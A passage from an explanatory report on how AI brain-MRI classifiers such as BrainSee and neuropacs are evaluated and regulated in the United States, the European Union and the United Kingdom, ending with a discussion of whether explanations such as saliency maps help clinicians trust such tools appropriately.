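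In its summary, the FDA also concludes from the high specificity that BrainSee can identify most patients who will not progress. BrainSee gave low scores to 77 of the 80 patients who did not progress. But a doctor looking at a low score does not know whether the patient will progress, so the relevant figure is the NPV, the share of patients with low scores who do not progress.

### What BrainSee adds to simpler measurements

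Age alone predicts progression fairly well. In the study, a third of patients aged 55 to 65 developed dementia, and 81% of those aged 85 or over did. Predicting dementia for everyone aged 75 or over would have had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 68%, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. BrainSee's balanced accuracy was 85%, so it did more than estimate age.

Nick Fox's question about whether the prediction depends mainly on a shrunken hippocampus is harder to settle. Darmiyan replied in a comment on the Alzforum article with a comparison in 409 patients.

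| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampal volume alone | 65.0% | 78.2% | 71.6% |
| BrainSee | 84.3% | 81.6% | 83.0% |

BrainSee gained 11 points, but it also used the patient's age, sex and two clinical scores. Those scores should help a great deal on their own, because someone who already has trouble with daily tasks is closer to meeting the definition of dementia. A commenter from Stanford University suspected that a simple model using hippocampal volume and the two scores would come close to BrainSee. Darmiyan's comparison didn't include such a model, but a clinic needs that test because it already has all three numbers.

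The same commenter worried about overfitting, since models often do worse on new patients than on those their developers used. The FDA's study partly addresses this concern, because the special controls require test data independent of the training data, and balanced accuracy was about the same as in Darmiyan's comparison. However, the two differed widely in sensitivity (84% versus 73%) and specificity (82% versus 96%). Darmiyan may have changed the cut-off or the software between them, and a doctor should go by the FDA's figures.

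Fox also wanted peer-reviewed studies. The accuracies of 88% to 91% that Darmiyan had presented earlier came from a preprint and conference abstracts. In the FDA's study, BrainSee was right for 163 of 198 patients, or 82%.

Other specialists doubted that this kind of test is the best way to predict dementia. Kate Papp of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston expected that good prediction would require blood tests and genetics as well as scans and cognitive scores. Another commenter pointed out that a p-tau217 blood test is easier for most patients than an MRI. The blood test detects the disease's proteins but doesn't predict how soon symptoms will worsen, so the two tests could complement each other. BrainSee's list price was $1,500, though Darmiyan offered it for $300 while it waited for Medicare to decide on coverage.

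### The doctors and patients BrainSee still had to reach

Of the 198 patients, 178 (89.9%) were white, seven were Black, seven were Asian, five were multiracial and one had no recorded race. Only three of the Black patients progressed, so any estimate of BrainSee's sensitivity in Black patients would rest on those three. The FDA acknowledged that performance in other groups was uncertain and required a post-market study to address this.

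That study has to include Black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority patients, people with less education, people with other illnesses, and patients from community clinics. It also has to record what happened to patients who got a wrong result, including any harm from treatment. According to MedPath's *FDA Approves 7-Year Post-Market Study for BrainSee Alzheimer's Progression Prediction Tool*, the study will last seven years. Since BrainSee reached the market in 2024, the full results cannot be available before 2031.

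Darmiyan also had to show that doctors could use the software correctly. It watched 15 doctors from neurology, geriatrics, psychiatry, family practice and internal medicine work through realistic cases. Most completed all eight critical tasks, which included entering the data and interpreting the score. Users made three errors because they misunderstood either what the output meant or which patients the software was for.

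Three such errors among 15 trained doctors are not reassuring, even if one person made more than one of them. The doctors knew they were being watched, and more people would probably misread a score in a busy clinic. To reduce the risk, the FDA relied on an interpretation guide for physicians and a guide for patients. The test measured only whether doctors understood the score, so it did not show whether the score improved their predictions.

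### How neuropacs sorts three diseases

Parkinson's disease, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy can all cause slowness and stiffness, and specialists confuse them. Neuropacs is meant to help tell them apart. Practical Neurology reports that *Automated Imaging Differentiation for Parkinsonism* (Vaillancourt, Barmpoutis and colleagues, 2025), a study in *JAMA Neurology*, informed the FDA's decision. The study cites earlier work in which 42 of 134 people diagnosed with multiple system atrophy turned out at autopsy to have progressive supranuclear palsy or Lewy body disease, a group that includes Parkinson's disease.

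The second author, Angelos Barmpoutis, is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Neuropacs, according to the University of Florida's *UF research helps establish new FDA pathway for Parkinson’s diagnostics*. His role in the company is a reason for another team to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The method uses a diffusion scan that takes less than ten minutes on a strong-magnet (3-tesla) MRI machine. From this scan, the software calculates two quantities in each of 132 brain regions. One is free water, the share of water that moves without obstruction between cells, which tends to rise as tissue degenerates. The other measures how strongly the remaining water moves in one direction, as it does along intact nerve fibres.

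These 264 numbers, with age and sex, go into a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the patient by whether the total falls above or below a threshold. Removing age and sex made almost no difference, so nearly all the useful information comes from the scan.

### Three neurologists had to agree

From July 2021 to January 2024, 21 specialist centres in the United States and Canada recruited people aged 40 to 80. A neurologist at each centre recorded an examination of the patient on video, reviewed the ordinary MRI scans and made a diagnosis. Two neurologists elsewhere then made their own diagnoses from the video, the scans and the clinical ratings, without knowing the first. A patient entered the study only if all three agreed. The researchers ran the software after the clinical visit, and it had no influence on the diagnosis.

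This is a stronger reference standard than one doctor's opinion, but it left out patients whose diagnosis divided the experts, for whom a neurologist would most want the software. Of 316 eligible patients, the researchers excluded 67 (21%) because the neurologists disagreed, because all three considered multiple system atrophy or progressive supranuclear palsy only "possible", or because the patient could not have an MRI.

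The software separated Parkinson's disease from the other two with an AUC of 0.96 on the test patients but only 0.92 on the patients used to train it. The training figure is normally higher, so this result suggests how much the test patients' clear diagnoses helped. Most of the training patients came from older records in which a single neurologist had made the diagnosis, and those records probably contained more diagnostic errors and harder cases.

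The patients with Parkinson's disease in the test set were also easy to recognise because they had been diagnosed for an average of 6.4 years, compared with under two years for the other groups. Doctors are usually unsure at the start of the illness, and the study provides little evidence about people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's. Among patients with multiple system atrophy, those with milder symptoms were less likely to be correctly identified by the software as not having Parkinson's disease. Vaillancourt and colleagues found no significant link between symptom severity and correct identification for progressive supranuclear palsy.

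### Results at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals

The researchers trained the software on 500 people, 396 from older records and 104 from the new study, and tested it on the new study's other 145 patients. All 21 centres had patients in both the training and test sets, so this was not an external validation.

To test the software at unfamiliar hospitals, the researchers also trained it without the new patients from six centres, then tested it on those patients. They repeated this 49 times with different centres held out, and also repeated the ordinary split 49 times. The table gives the AUCs.

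| Task | Main test, 145 patients | Average of 49 ordinary splits | Average of 49 tests on held-out centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parkinson's or either of the others | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Multiple system atrophy or progressive supranuclear palsy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Parkinson's or multiple system atrophy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Parkinson's or progressive supranuclear palsy | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

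The software lost accuracy at new centres on every task, though much less than the worst research classifiers did. The biggest drop was in distinguishing Parkinson's disease from multiple system atrophy. The paper's first held-out test gave 0.96 for that pair, but the average of 0.87 is more useful. That average comes from reshuffling the same 249 patients, all seen at specialist centres, so accuracy could be lower at a general hospital.

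Three of the four tasks also leave out patients with one of the diseases. A clinic doesn't know in advance which disease to leave out, so the first task is the closest to what a neurologist faces. At its cut-off, the software recognised 74 of the 85 patients who had one of the two rarer diseases (87%) and 53 of the 60 with Parkinson's (88%).

In that test set, 59% of the patients had one of the rarer diseases, and the PPV for them was 91%. If only 20% of the people scanned at a clinic had one of these diseases, the PPV would fall to 65%, while the NPV would rise from 83% to 96%. A result of Parkinson's would then be more reliable than a result of a rarer disease.

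Each patient had a second diffusion scan straight after the first, and the AUCs from those scans were similar, between 0.94 and 0.98. This is some evidence of repeatability, but similar AUCs do not show that individual patients got the same result both times. Scanning each person on two different machines would be a harder test, though the study did include scanners from three manufacturers.

### What the autopsies add

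To check the software against pathology, the researchers trained it without the brain donors' data and then tested it on 49 of the donors. Their last scans were a median of 34 months before autopsy.

| Disease at autopsy | Brains | Software right | Last clinical diagnosis right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parkinson's disease | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple system atrophy | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 39 | 36 | 33 |
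| Total | 49 | 46 (94%) | 40 (82%) |

This is the best evidence in the study because it does not depend on the neurologists' opinions, but it is less decisive than the totals suggest. Answering "progressive supranuclear palsy" every time would have been right for 39 of the 49 brains, or 80%. The software was right for six more brains than the doctors were. With so few brains, that lead may or may not be distinguishable from chance, depending on how many patients both got wrong.

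Only four of the donors came from the new study, and the software was right about all four. In two of these cases, all three neurologists had agreed on a "possible" diagnosis that proved wrong. The main test excluded uncertain patients like these. Two correct answers are encouraging, but a study of such patients would need many more cases. Vaillancourt and colleagues plan to analyse uncertain cases and compare the software with autopsy as more brains become available.

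The FDA (2026) dealt with some of these gaps by limiting the intended use. Doctors must first exclude other causes of the symptoms, such as dementia with Lewy bodies, vascular disease and drug side effects, none of which the study tested. But the order covers everyone aged 40 and over, while the study included no one over 80. It also lets doctors use neuropacs on any patient thought to have one of the three diseases, including those whose diagnosis is uncertain. The company said in a Business Wire release that its technology draws on more than 1,000 imaging datasets, so the FDA may have seen more evidence than the paper contains.

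### Two sets of special controls

The special controls that the FDA wrote for BrainSee and neuropacs also apply to their future competitors. The two sets share much of their wording, so the differences are easy to see.

| Subject | BrainSee's type: predicts the course of mild cognitive impairment | Neuropacs's type: helps diagnose Parkinson-like diseases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical testing | Under expected conditions of use, in the intended patients | Same |
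| What the tests must show | Accuracy, precision and reproducibility against a clinically relevant reference standard | Accuracy and reproducibility against a clinically relevant reference standard |
| Test patients | Must represent patients seen in ordinary practice | No separate requirement |
| Independence from training data | Required | Not stated |
| Measures to report | Objective measures, with sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV as examples | Objective measures, with no examples |
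| Data collected after sale | Required, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough | None |
| Software checks and hazard analysis | Required | Required |
| Usability test | Required | None |
| Labelling for doctors | Test results, training population, untested groups, risks of misreading, not for use alone | Same, plus how to fit the software into the diagnostic process |
| Labelling for patients | Explains the output and the risk if it is wrong | None |

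Risk does not easily explain the usability difference, because the FDA lists misinterpretation and overreliance among the dangers of both types of tool. It relies on usability testing and labelling to control them for BrainSee's type, but on labelling alone for neuropacs's. One possible reason is that family doctors can use BrainSee, while neuropacs is for neurologists and neuroradiologists, who should understand its three diseases better. The FDA does not reserve usability testing for tools that make predictions, since its rule for software that helps diagnose autism in children, in eCFR's *Neurological Diagnostic Devices* (2026), also requires a usability assessment.

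The lack of a postmarket requirement for neuropacs is also puzzling. In its study, 225 of the 249 patients (90.4%) were white and five were Black. BrainSee's sample was 89.9% white, and the FDA required a new study because of this. The neuropacs company only has to list the groups for whom it has not validated the software. The neuropacs study recruited patients as they came, while BrainSee's used old records and lost half its eligible patients. That difference may have given the FDA more confidence in the neuropacs figures overall, but it does not show that they hold for Black patients.

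BrainSee's test also seems to fall short of the rule the FDA wrote for this type of device. The rule requires test patients to represent those seen in ordinary practice, and the FDA acknowledges in its summary that BrainSee's did not fully do so. The rule also requires precision and reproducibility, but the summary reports no repeat scans. Under a strict reading, BrainSee would have stayed off the market until Darmiyan had run a five-year study in more varied patients. The FDA instead allowed it to be sold with the uncertainty stated on the label and a study to follow.

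The FDA's controls for Neuropacs leave more to its reviewers, because they don't require a later company to keep its test patients separate from its training patients. A reviewer would very probably insist on this anyway, since the agency asks companies in its draft guidance on AI devices how they kept the two groups apart. But the FDA could easily have written the requirement into the rule, as it had for BrainSee two years earlier.

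### NEXT-Cue

NEXT-Cue is the second product with a claim like BrainSee's, and it very likely went through the 510(k) route. Diagnostic Imaging does not name the route, but it reports that the FDA "clears" the software, the usual word for a 510(k). BrainSee is the obvious predicate, and in June 2026 the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device listed no product from any other manufacturer.

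Diagnostic Imaging gives no accuracy figures for NEXT-Cue either. If the company used BrainSee as its predicate, it had to meet the controls in the left-hand column of the table above, including independent test data and a usability test. The FDA could have waived the requirement to collect data after sale.

The most useful evidence would be a test of NEXT-Cue and BrainSee on the same patients, like Cercare's comparison with its predicate for tumour outlines. Comparing NEXT-Cue's published figures with BrainSee's 72.9% and 96.3% would be much weaker evidence, because both sets of figures depend on which patients the companies left out. The two tools may also be intended for different patients. BrainSee is only for the amnestic form of mild cognitive impairment. If NEXT-Cue covers other forms, fewer of its patients will probably develop Alzheimer's disease, and a larger share of its positive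 results will be wrong. NEXT-Cue will have been on sale for more than four years before the full results of BrainSee's required study can be available.

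## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom assess the same tools?

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a brain MRI classifier gathers the evidence and, for most software, pays a notified body to check it. Notified bodies are private organisations that EU countries authorise for this work, and no public agency reviews the classifier before it goes on sale. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer then declares that the product meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adds the CE mark and can sell it in every member state.

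Take the hypothetical classifier for memory clinics again, which is meant to help neurologists decide whether to order an amyloid test.

### Which risk class the classifier falls into

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of the regulation covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance applies the rule by asking how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines what the doctor does. The likely results for brain imaging software are:

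| What the company claims | Likely class |
| --- | --- |
| It measures brain volumes for the doctor to take into account | IIa |
| It helps the doctor decide whether to order an amyloid test | IIa |
| It diagnoses Alzheimer's disease | IIb |
| It diagnoses an acute stroke | III |

Intended use therefore matters as much as it does in the United States, but the European Union is stricter about lower-risk tools in one respect. Software that only measures the hippocampus still needs to be assessed by a notified body, because its output informs a diagnosis.

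The company proposes the class and the notified body checks it. Choosing between IIa and IIb is a matter of judgement here. If the tool reports "something else", the neurologist may never order the amyloid test, and the patient may miss a drug that works only in early disease. A cautious notified body could consider that serious harm and insist on IIb.

### What the notified body checks

The notified body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. It also reviews the technical file, which describes the software, its risks and the clinical evidence. After certification, it audits the company at least once a year. Certificates last up to five years.

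The notified body can examine files for class IIa and IIb devices by sampling, so a large manufacturer with many similar products may get a new one onto the market while the notified body examines the file of another in the same category. If a start-up has only one product, the notified body will read that product's file.

The clinical part of the file for software has three components, which EU guidance on the MDR sets out.

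To establish a *valid clinical association*, the company has to show that the software's output is linked to the disease. It can often do this from published research, without testing its own product. For a classifier based on brain shrinkage, the link to Alzheimer's dementia is easy to document. The link to Alzheimer's disease as the 2024 criteria define it is weaker, because those criteria treat shrinkage as a non-specific sign. A careful notified body would ask the company which of the two it means.

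To establish technical performance, the company has to show that the software accurately and reliably produces the intended output from a scan. Tests would include scanning the same people twice, using scanners from several manufacturers, and comparing the software's outline of the hippocampus with an expert's.

The company has to demonstrate clinical performance, meaning that the output is clinically relevant in the intended patients. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are evidence of this. The study of 420 memory-clinic patients described earlier would be good evidence, but the guidance also allows companies to use existing scans and records, which carry the selection risks illustrated by BrainSee's study.

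These components cover rungs 1 and 2 of the ladder of evidence. The MDR requires a clinical benefit, but its definition includes a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, and a company can argue that correct diagnostic information has this effect. A reader study would strengthen the file, but Rule 11 does not require one.

The biggest difference from the US system is that the FDA's special controls apply to every product of a given type, while under the MDR each company decides how much clinical evidence its device needs and justifies that to the notified body. Two companies with similar classifiers could therefore reach the market on quite different evidence. One advantage of the MDR over a 510(k) is that a company does not have to name an older product and can't pass simply by matching a mediocre one.

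### What the public can read afterwards

The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. For a class IIa or IIb classifier, the notified body's assessment stays confidential. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, lists the product, its maker and its certificate, but not the product's sensitivity.

The FDA publishes much more, including the reader study for icobrain aria and BrainSee's failure to meet its sensitivity goal. A European neurologist can find such figures only if the company chooses to publish them, and Antonissen and colleagues found that many companies had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal.

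### Why the EU's AI Act applies too

The AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, including the MDR, and the product needs an outside assessment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this includes every AI medical device of class IIa or higher. The classifier needs assessment by a notified body, so it is high-risk whether it is placed in class IIa or IIb.

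FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists the duties on high-risk systems as including risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy (FEDIL also gives the dates below). Much of this overlaps with the MDR. The parts that would change most for the classifier's maker are:

| Subject | What the AI Act adds for the classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Data quality | Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients and places where hospitals will use it |
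| Logging | The software must automatically record events, so that staff can trace a wrong result to a scan and a software version |
| Information for users | Instructions must give the accuracy, the known limits and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people |
| Human oversight | Doctors must be able to understand the limits of the output and to override it |
| Accuracy | The level must be appropriate and consistent over time, and the company must declare it in the instructions |

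The rule on oversight specifically mentions automation bias, which the novices in the aneurysm study seemed to show. But the company can meet the rule through design and instructions, without testing whether doctors catch the software's errors. The requirement for "appropriate" accuracy also sets no number, so the notified body will again have to decide what is good enough.

The requirement for representative data could have a larger effect. A company whose test patients were as predominantly white as BrainSee's or neuropacs's would find it hard to argue that its data represent the population of a city such as Paris or Brussels. Checking for ethnic bias requires data on patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The AI Act allows makers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Amendments passed in 2026 extend that permission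 to organisations that use the systems, so a hospital could itself check whether a classifier's errors differ by ethnic group.

### The dates now in law

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The proposal led to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

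| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act's duties with those in product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for stand-alone systems outside the product laws, such as software for screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

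A classifier that goes on sale before 2 August 2028 is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the software unchanged, which would be bad for hospitals because a network trained on 2027's scanners may need retraining by 2030. The duties might still apply to these older products in public hospitals after the final deadline, but that depends on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, which may differ between countries.

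The amendments also leave a gap in the supply of reviewers. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028, but the duties start six months later. Once that period ends, a notified body that wants to check classifiers against the AI Act will apparently need a separate designation, though the amended law lets it apply for both roles in a single application.

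### The proposed reform of the device rules

A second reform is still going through the EU's institutions. On 16 December 2025 the Commission published the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the MDR and the equivalent law for laboratory tests. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a law firm's summary, describes the changes that matter most for brain MRI software:

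- Diagnostic software would generally start in class I, with listed exceptions that move it up.
- Certificates would no longer expire, though notified bodies would still review devices periodically.
- Companies with class IIb devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of every year, and those with class IIa devices only when necessary.
- Some devices could rely on non-clinical evidence alone, and companies could make more use of computer simulation.

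The new Rule 11 is the most important of these. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the main benefit of a lower class is that the device no longer needs a notified body. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, so software that dropped to class I would also avoid review under the AI Act, unless it fell under another part of the Act.

The memory-clinic classifier would probably not drop that far, because Alzheimer's disease is serious and the exceptions would put the classifier in a higher class. The class of software that only reports volumes is harder to predict. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much would change in practice, since the wording could put software in class IIa even when it concerns "non-serious situations".

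The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections, A and B, and only products under Section A laws have to meet the high-risk duties in full. The Commission proposed moving the MDR to Section B, but in May 2026 Parliament and the Council of member states agreed to leave it in Section A. As a compromise, the Commission can now waive individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

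Parliament's public health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, responded the same day by warning about exemptions from the AI Act, so the exemption seems to be back under discussion. The reform is not yet law, and a company planning to launch in 2027 has to assume that the current Rule 11 applies.

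### The arguments for and against lighter rules

Industry's main complaint is duplication. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, supports the move to Section B because it would spare companies a double burden. It also argues that Rule 11 systematically pushes software into higher classes than its risk justifies. Speakers at a November 2026 conference also asked for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay to the AI Act did not solve the problem, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive.

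The TÜV-Verband disagrees, arguing that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn fees from those checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Members of the American College of Radiology, who earn no such fees, had a related worry that Harrison.ai's petition would leave the checking to hospitals.

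Industry has a much stronger case for cutting duplicate paperwork than for dropping the notified body. If a company has already documented its risk management for the MDR, writing it up again for the AI Act protects nobody, and the 2026 amendments already let companies combine their quality systems under the two laws. But the notified body is often the only outside organization that sees the evidence before a class IIa or IIb product goes on sale in the EU, whereas radiologists in the United States can at least read the FDA's summary and judge the evidence for themselves. Lighter review would be easier to defend if companies had to publish their results, but the Commission's proposal would exempt devices that use well-established technology from the duty to publish summaries.

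### How a tool reaches the UK market

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The MDR never took effect in Great Britain, where the rules are still based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. A company can enter the British market in two ways, both of which require registering the device with the MHRA.

The simpler way to sell a tool in Great Britain is to use the CE mark. Great Britain accepts devices certified under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and the MHRA said in 2025 that it would consult on accepting them indefinitely. The maker of the memory-clinic classifier could therefore sell it in London with certification from a German notified body. The other way is to use the UK's own mark, UKCA, for which a British "approved body" takes the role of the notified body. The older British rules put much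 diagnostic software in class I, which manufacturers certify themselves. The MHRA has long planned to move such software into higher classes.

Accepting foreign approvals lets the UK avoid repeating other regulators' work, and companies might not otherwise bother to apply in a medium-sized market. But British patients then depend on decisions made elsewhere. If the EU moves volume-measuring software into class I, the same products could enter Britain with a CE mark that no outside reviewer has checked. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the reform and traces it to a review of the EU rules that began in 2024.

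In 2024, the MHRA set out plans to rely on approvals from Australia, Canada and the United States as well. Under this scheme, the maker of BrainSee might use its FDA authorisation to shorten a British review. The evidence would still be North American, so the reviewer would need to consider whether it holds for British patients.

Britain tightened its rules for monitoring devices in use in June 2025. Manufacturers selling there must now run a documented monitoring system and report serious incidents to the MHRA faster than before. The rules also apply to CE-marked products.

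### The AI Airlock and the national commission

In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, to find out where its rules do not suit AI. Companies in the sandbox work through a problem with the regulator, under supervision, before their product is in general use. The first round included software that drafts radiology report summaries and a system that monitors hospital AI tools for falling accuracy. It did not include a brain MRI classifier, but the question of how to monitor accuracy applies directly to one.

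Taking part in the Airlock does not authorise a product. The programme is valuable for what the MHRA learns, but it includes only a handful of products, chosen because they are hard to regulate, so it cannot show how the rules work for ordinary ones.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework during 2026. The ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston chairs it, and the deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. Her role gives patients a more formal voice than they had in the American dispute over exempting radiology software. The commission only advises, so the MHRA and ministers still have to turn any recommendation into rules.

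### NICE asks whether the NHS should pay

A CE mark allows a company to sell to the National Health Service (NHS), but doesn't oblige hospitals to buy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether a treatment or test is worth its cost. In 2022 it published a "medtech innovation briefing" on icobrain ms, Icometrix's software for measuring lesions and brain volume in multiple sclerosis. These briefings summarise the product, its price, the published studies and specialists' opinions. They do not recommend for or against using the product, so a hospital could not treat the briefing as approval.

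A full assessment would need to consider more than accuracy. NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and compares the QALYs gained with the money spent. As an example with invented prices, suppose the software costs £50 per scan and the NHS is willing to pay £25,000 per QALY. Using the software on 1,000 follow-up scans would cost £50,000, so it would have to produce at least two QALYs across those scans.

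Barnett and colleagues' study of a different multiple sclerosis tool implied that at most about 5% of follow-up scans, or 50 in 1,000, would lead to a change of treatment. The table shows how much each of those patients would have to gain, and how that amount changes if the new drug costs £5,000 more than the old one.

| Patients who change treatment | Extra drug cost per patient | Total cost | Gain needed per patient |
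| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | None | £50,000 | 0.04 QALYs, about two weeks in full health |
| 50 | £5,000 | £300,000 | 0.24 QALYs, about three months |
| 10 | £5,000 | £100,000 | 0.40 QALYs, about five months |

The price of the software hardly matters in the second row. The result depends almost entirely on the drugs and on how much patients gain from switching earlier, and no accuracy study measures that gain. A company could therefore satisfy its notified body and still have almost none of the evidence that NICE needs.

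NICE can partly address this problem by recommending a product for early use in the NHS while hospitals collect the missing evidence. It did so in 2025 for four tools that help doctors find fractures on X-rays, but it asked for more research first on software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Missed fractures usually become obvious within weeks, so hospitals can soon tell whether the software helps. The benefit of spotting one more lesion in multiple sclerosis may take years to appear, so a short trial period is much less informative.

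### The three systems compared

None of the three regulators would normally require the maker of the memory-clinic classifier to show that it improves patients' outcomes. In the table, the company claims only that the classifier helps neurologists choose whom to test.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom (Great Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews it | The FDA | A notified body | Usually nobody new, if it has a CE mark; otherwise an approved body |
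| Evidence required | Accuracy against a clinically relevant reference standard, under special controls for that type of device | Link to the disease, technical performance and clinical performance, at a level the company justifies | As for the CE mark; NICE separately considers benefit and cost |
| Test against an older product | Yes for a 510(k), no for a De Novo | No | No |
| Public disclosure | Summary of the FDA's decision, usually with test results | Entry in EUDAMED; no performance summary below class III | Entry in the MHRA's register; NICE's documents, if it looks at the product |
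| Follow-up | Reports of harm; new studies only if the FDA asks, as it did for BrainSee | Monitoring plan, safety reports and yearly audits; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Monitoring system and incident reports to the MHRA |

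## Does explaining the output help clinicians trust it rightly?

Regulators can require manufacturers to describe their software's limits, as the EU's AI Act will, but they can't ensure that doctors weigh the output well. Doctors trust a tool appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many studies of explanations instead measure whether doctors trust the tool more.

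Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 75% of scans. With a classifier, the radiologist adopts its answer on a fixed share of scans, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest unaided. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the radiologist follows it on 70% of scans, the radiologist's accuracy is 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 75% = 78.5%.

| Tool is right on | Accuracy if the radiologist follows it on 70% of scans | Accuracy if the radiologist follows it on 90% of scans |
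| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of scans | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| 60% of scans | 64.5% | 61.5% |

Trusting the tool more raises the radiologist's accuracy by one point with the good tool and lowers it by three with the poor one, and the poor tool leaves the radiologist less accurate than working alone. A radiologist who follows a tool indiscriminately will always end up between their unaided accuracy and the tool's.

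Now suppose the radiologist follows the better tool on 90% of the scans it gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong. The radiologist then follows the tool on 82% of scans overall, and accuracy rises to 85.5%, higher than either achieves alone. Most of the improvement comes from catching the tool's mistakes. An explanation is therefore useful if it helps doctors tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

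### Testing, confidence and reasons

"Transparency" can mean telling doctors how the tool was tested, how certain its result is for a given scan, or why it gave that result. A company can provide any one of these without the others.

Test results describe the product, so they are the same for every patient, but they can change doctors' attitudes quickly. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate their trust in a classifier from 0 to 10. The average rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after the neurosurgeons saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used it, with explanations, on 25 scans.

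Software can express its confidence in each scan's diagnosis as a calibrated probability or through conformal prediction, which Cao and colleagues include among the methods that let software abstain. In conformal prediction, the software lists every diagnosis it can't rule out. The company uses past patients to set the rule for ruling out diagnoses, so that the list contains the right one for, say, 90% of them. A clear scan might get one diagnosis, and a doubtful scan might get two. The 90% is an average over all patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones.

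Reasons are the hardest to supply, because a neural network's answer comes from millions of small calculations that have no obvious medical meaning.

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published joint guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in June 2024. The principles, which are not legally binding, advise companies to describe a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". A company can therefore follow them without explaining any individual result. They also advise companies to fit the information to its audience and supply it when the user needs it, for example as an on-screen warning instead of a line in a manual.

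### How software makes an explanation

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) sorts explanations by whether they use features of the image, examples or rules. Saliency maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the output, belong to the feature group and dominate research on medical images. Suppose a classifier has decided that a tumour is a glioblastoma. A method called SmoothGrad would make the map like this:

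1. The software records the classifier's score for glioblastoma.
2. For each voxel (a small cube of the scan, the 3D version of a pixel), it calculates how much the score would change if that voxel were slightly brighter.
3. It adds random noise to the scan, repeats the calculation on many such copies, and averages the results, because a map from one copy is speckled.
4. It converts the averages to colours and lays them over the scan.

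The last step in making a heatmap involves choices that the doctor doesn't see. Some voxels push the score up and others push it down. *Estimating Gender and Age from Brain Structural MRI of Children and Adolescents* (2021) ignored the direction, so both kinds looked equally important. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) instead set the negative values to zero, trimmed the most extreme 1%, stretched the rest to run from 0 to 1, and blurred the result. This stretching gives nearly every map a bright red area, even when the classifier's confidence is low.

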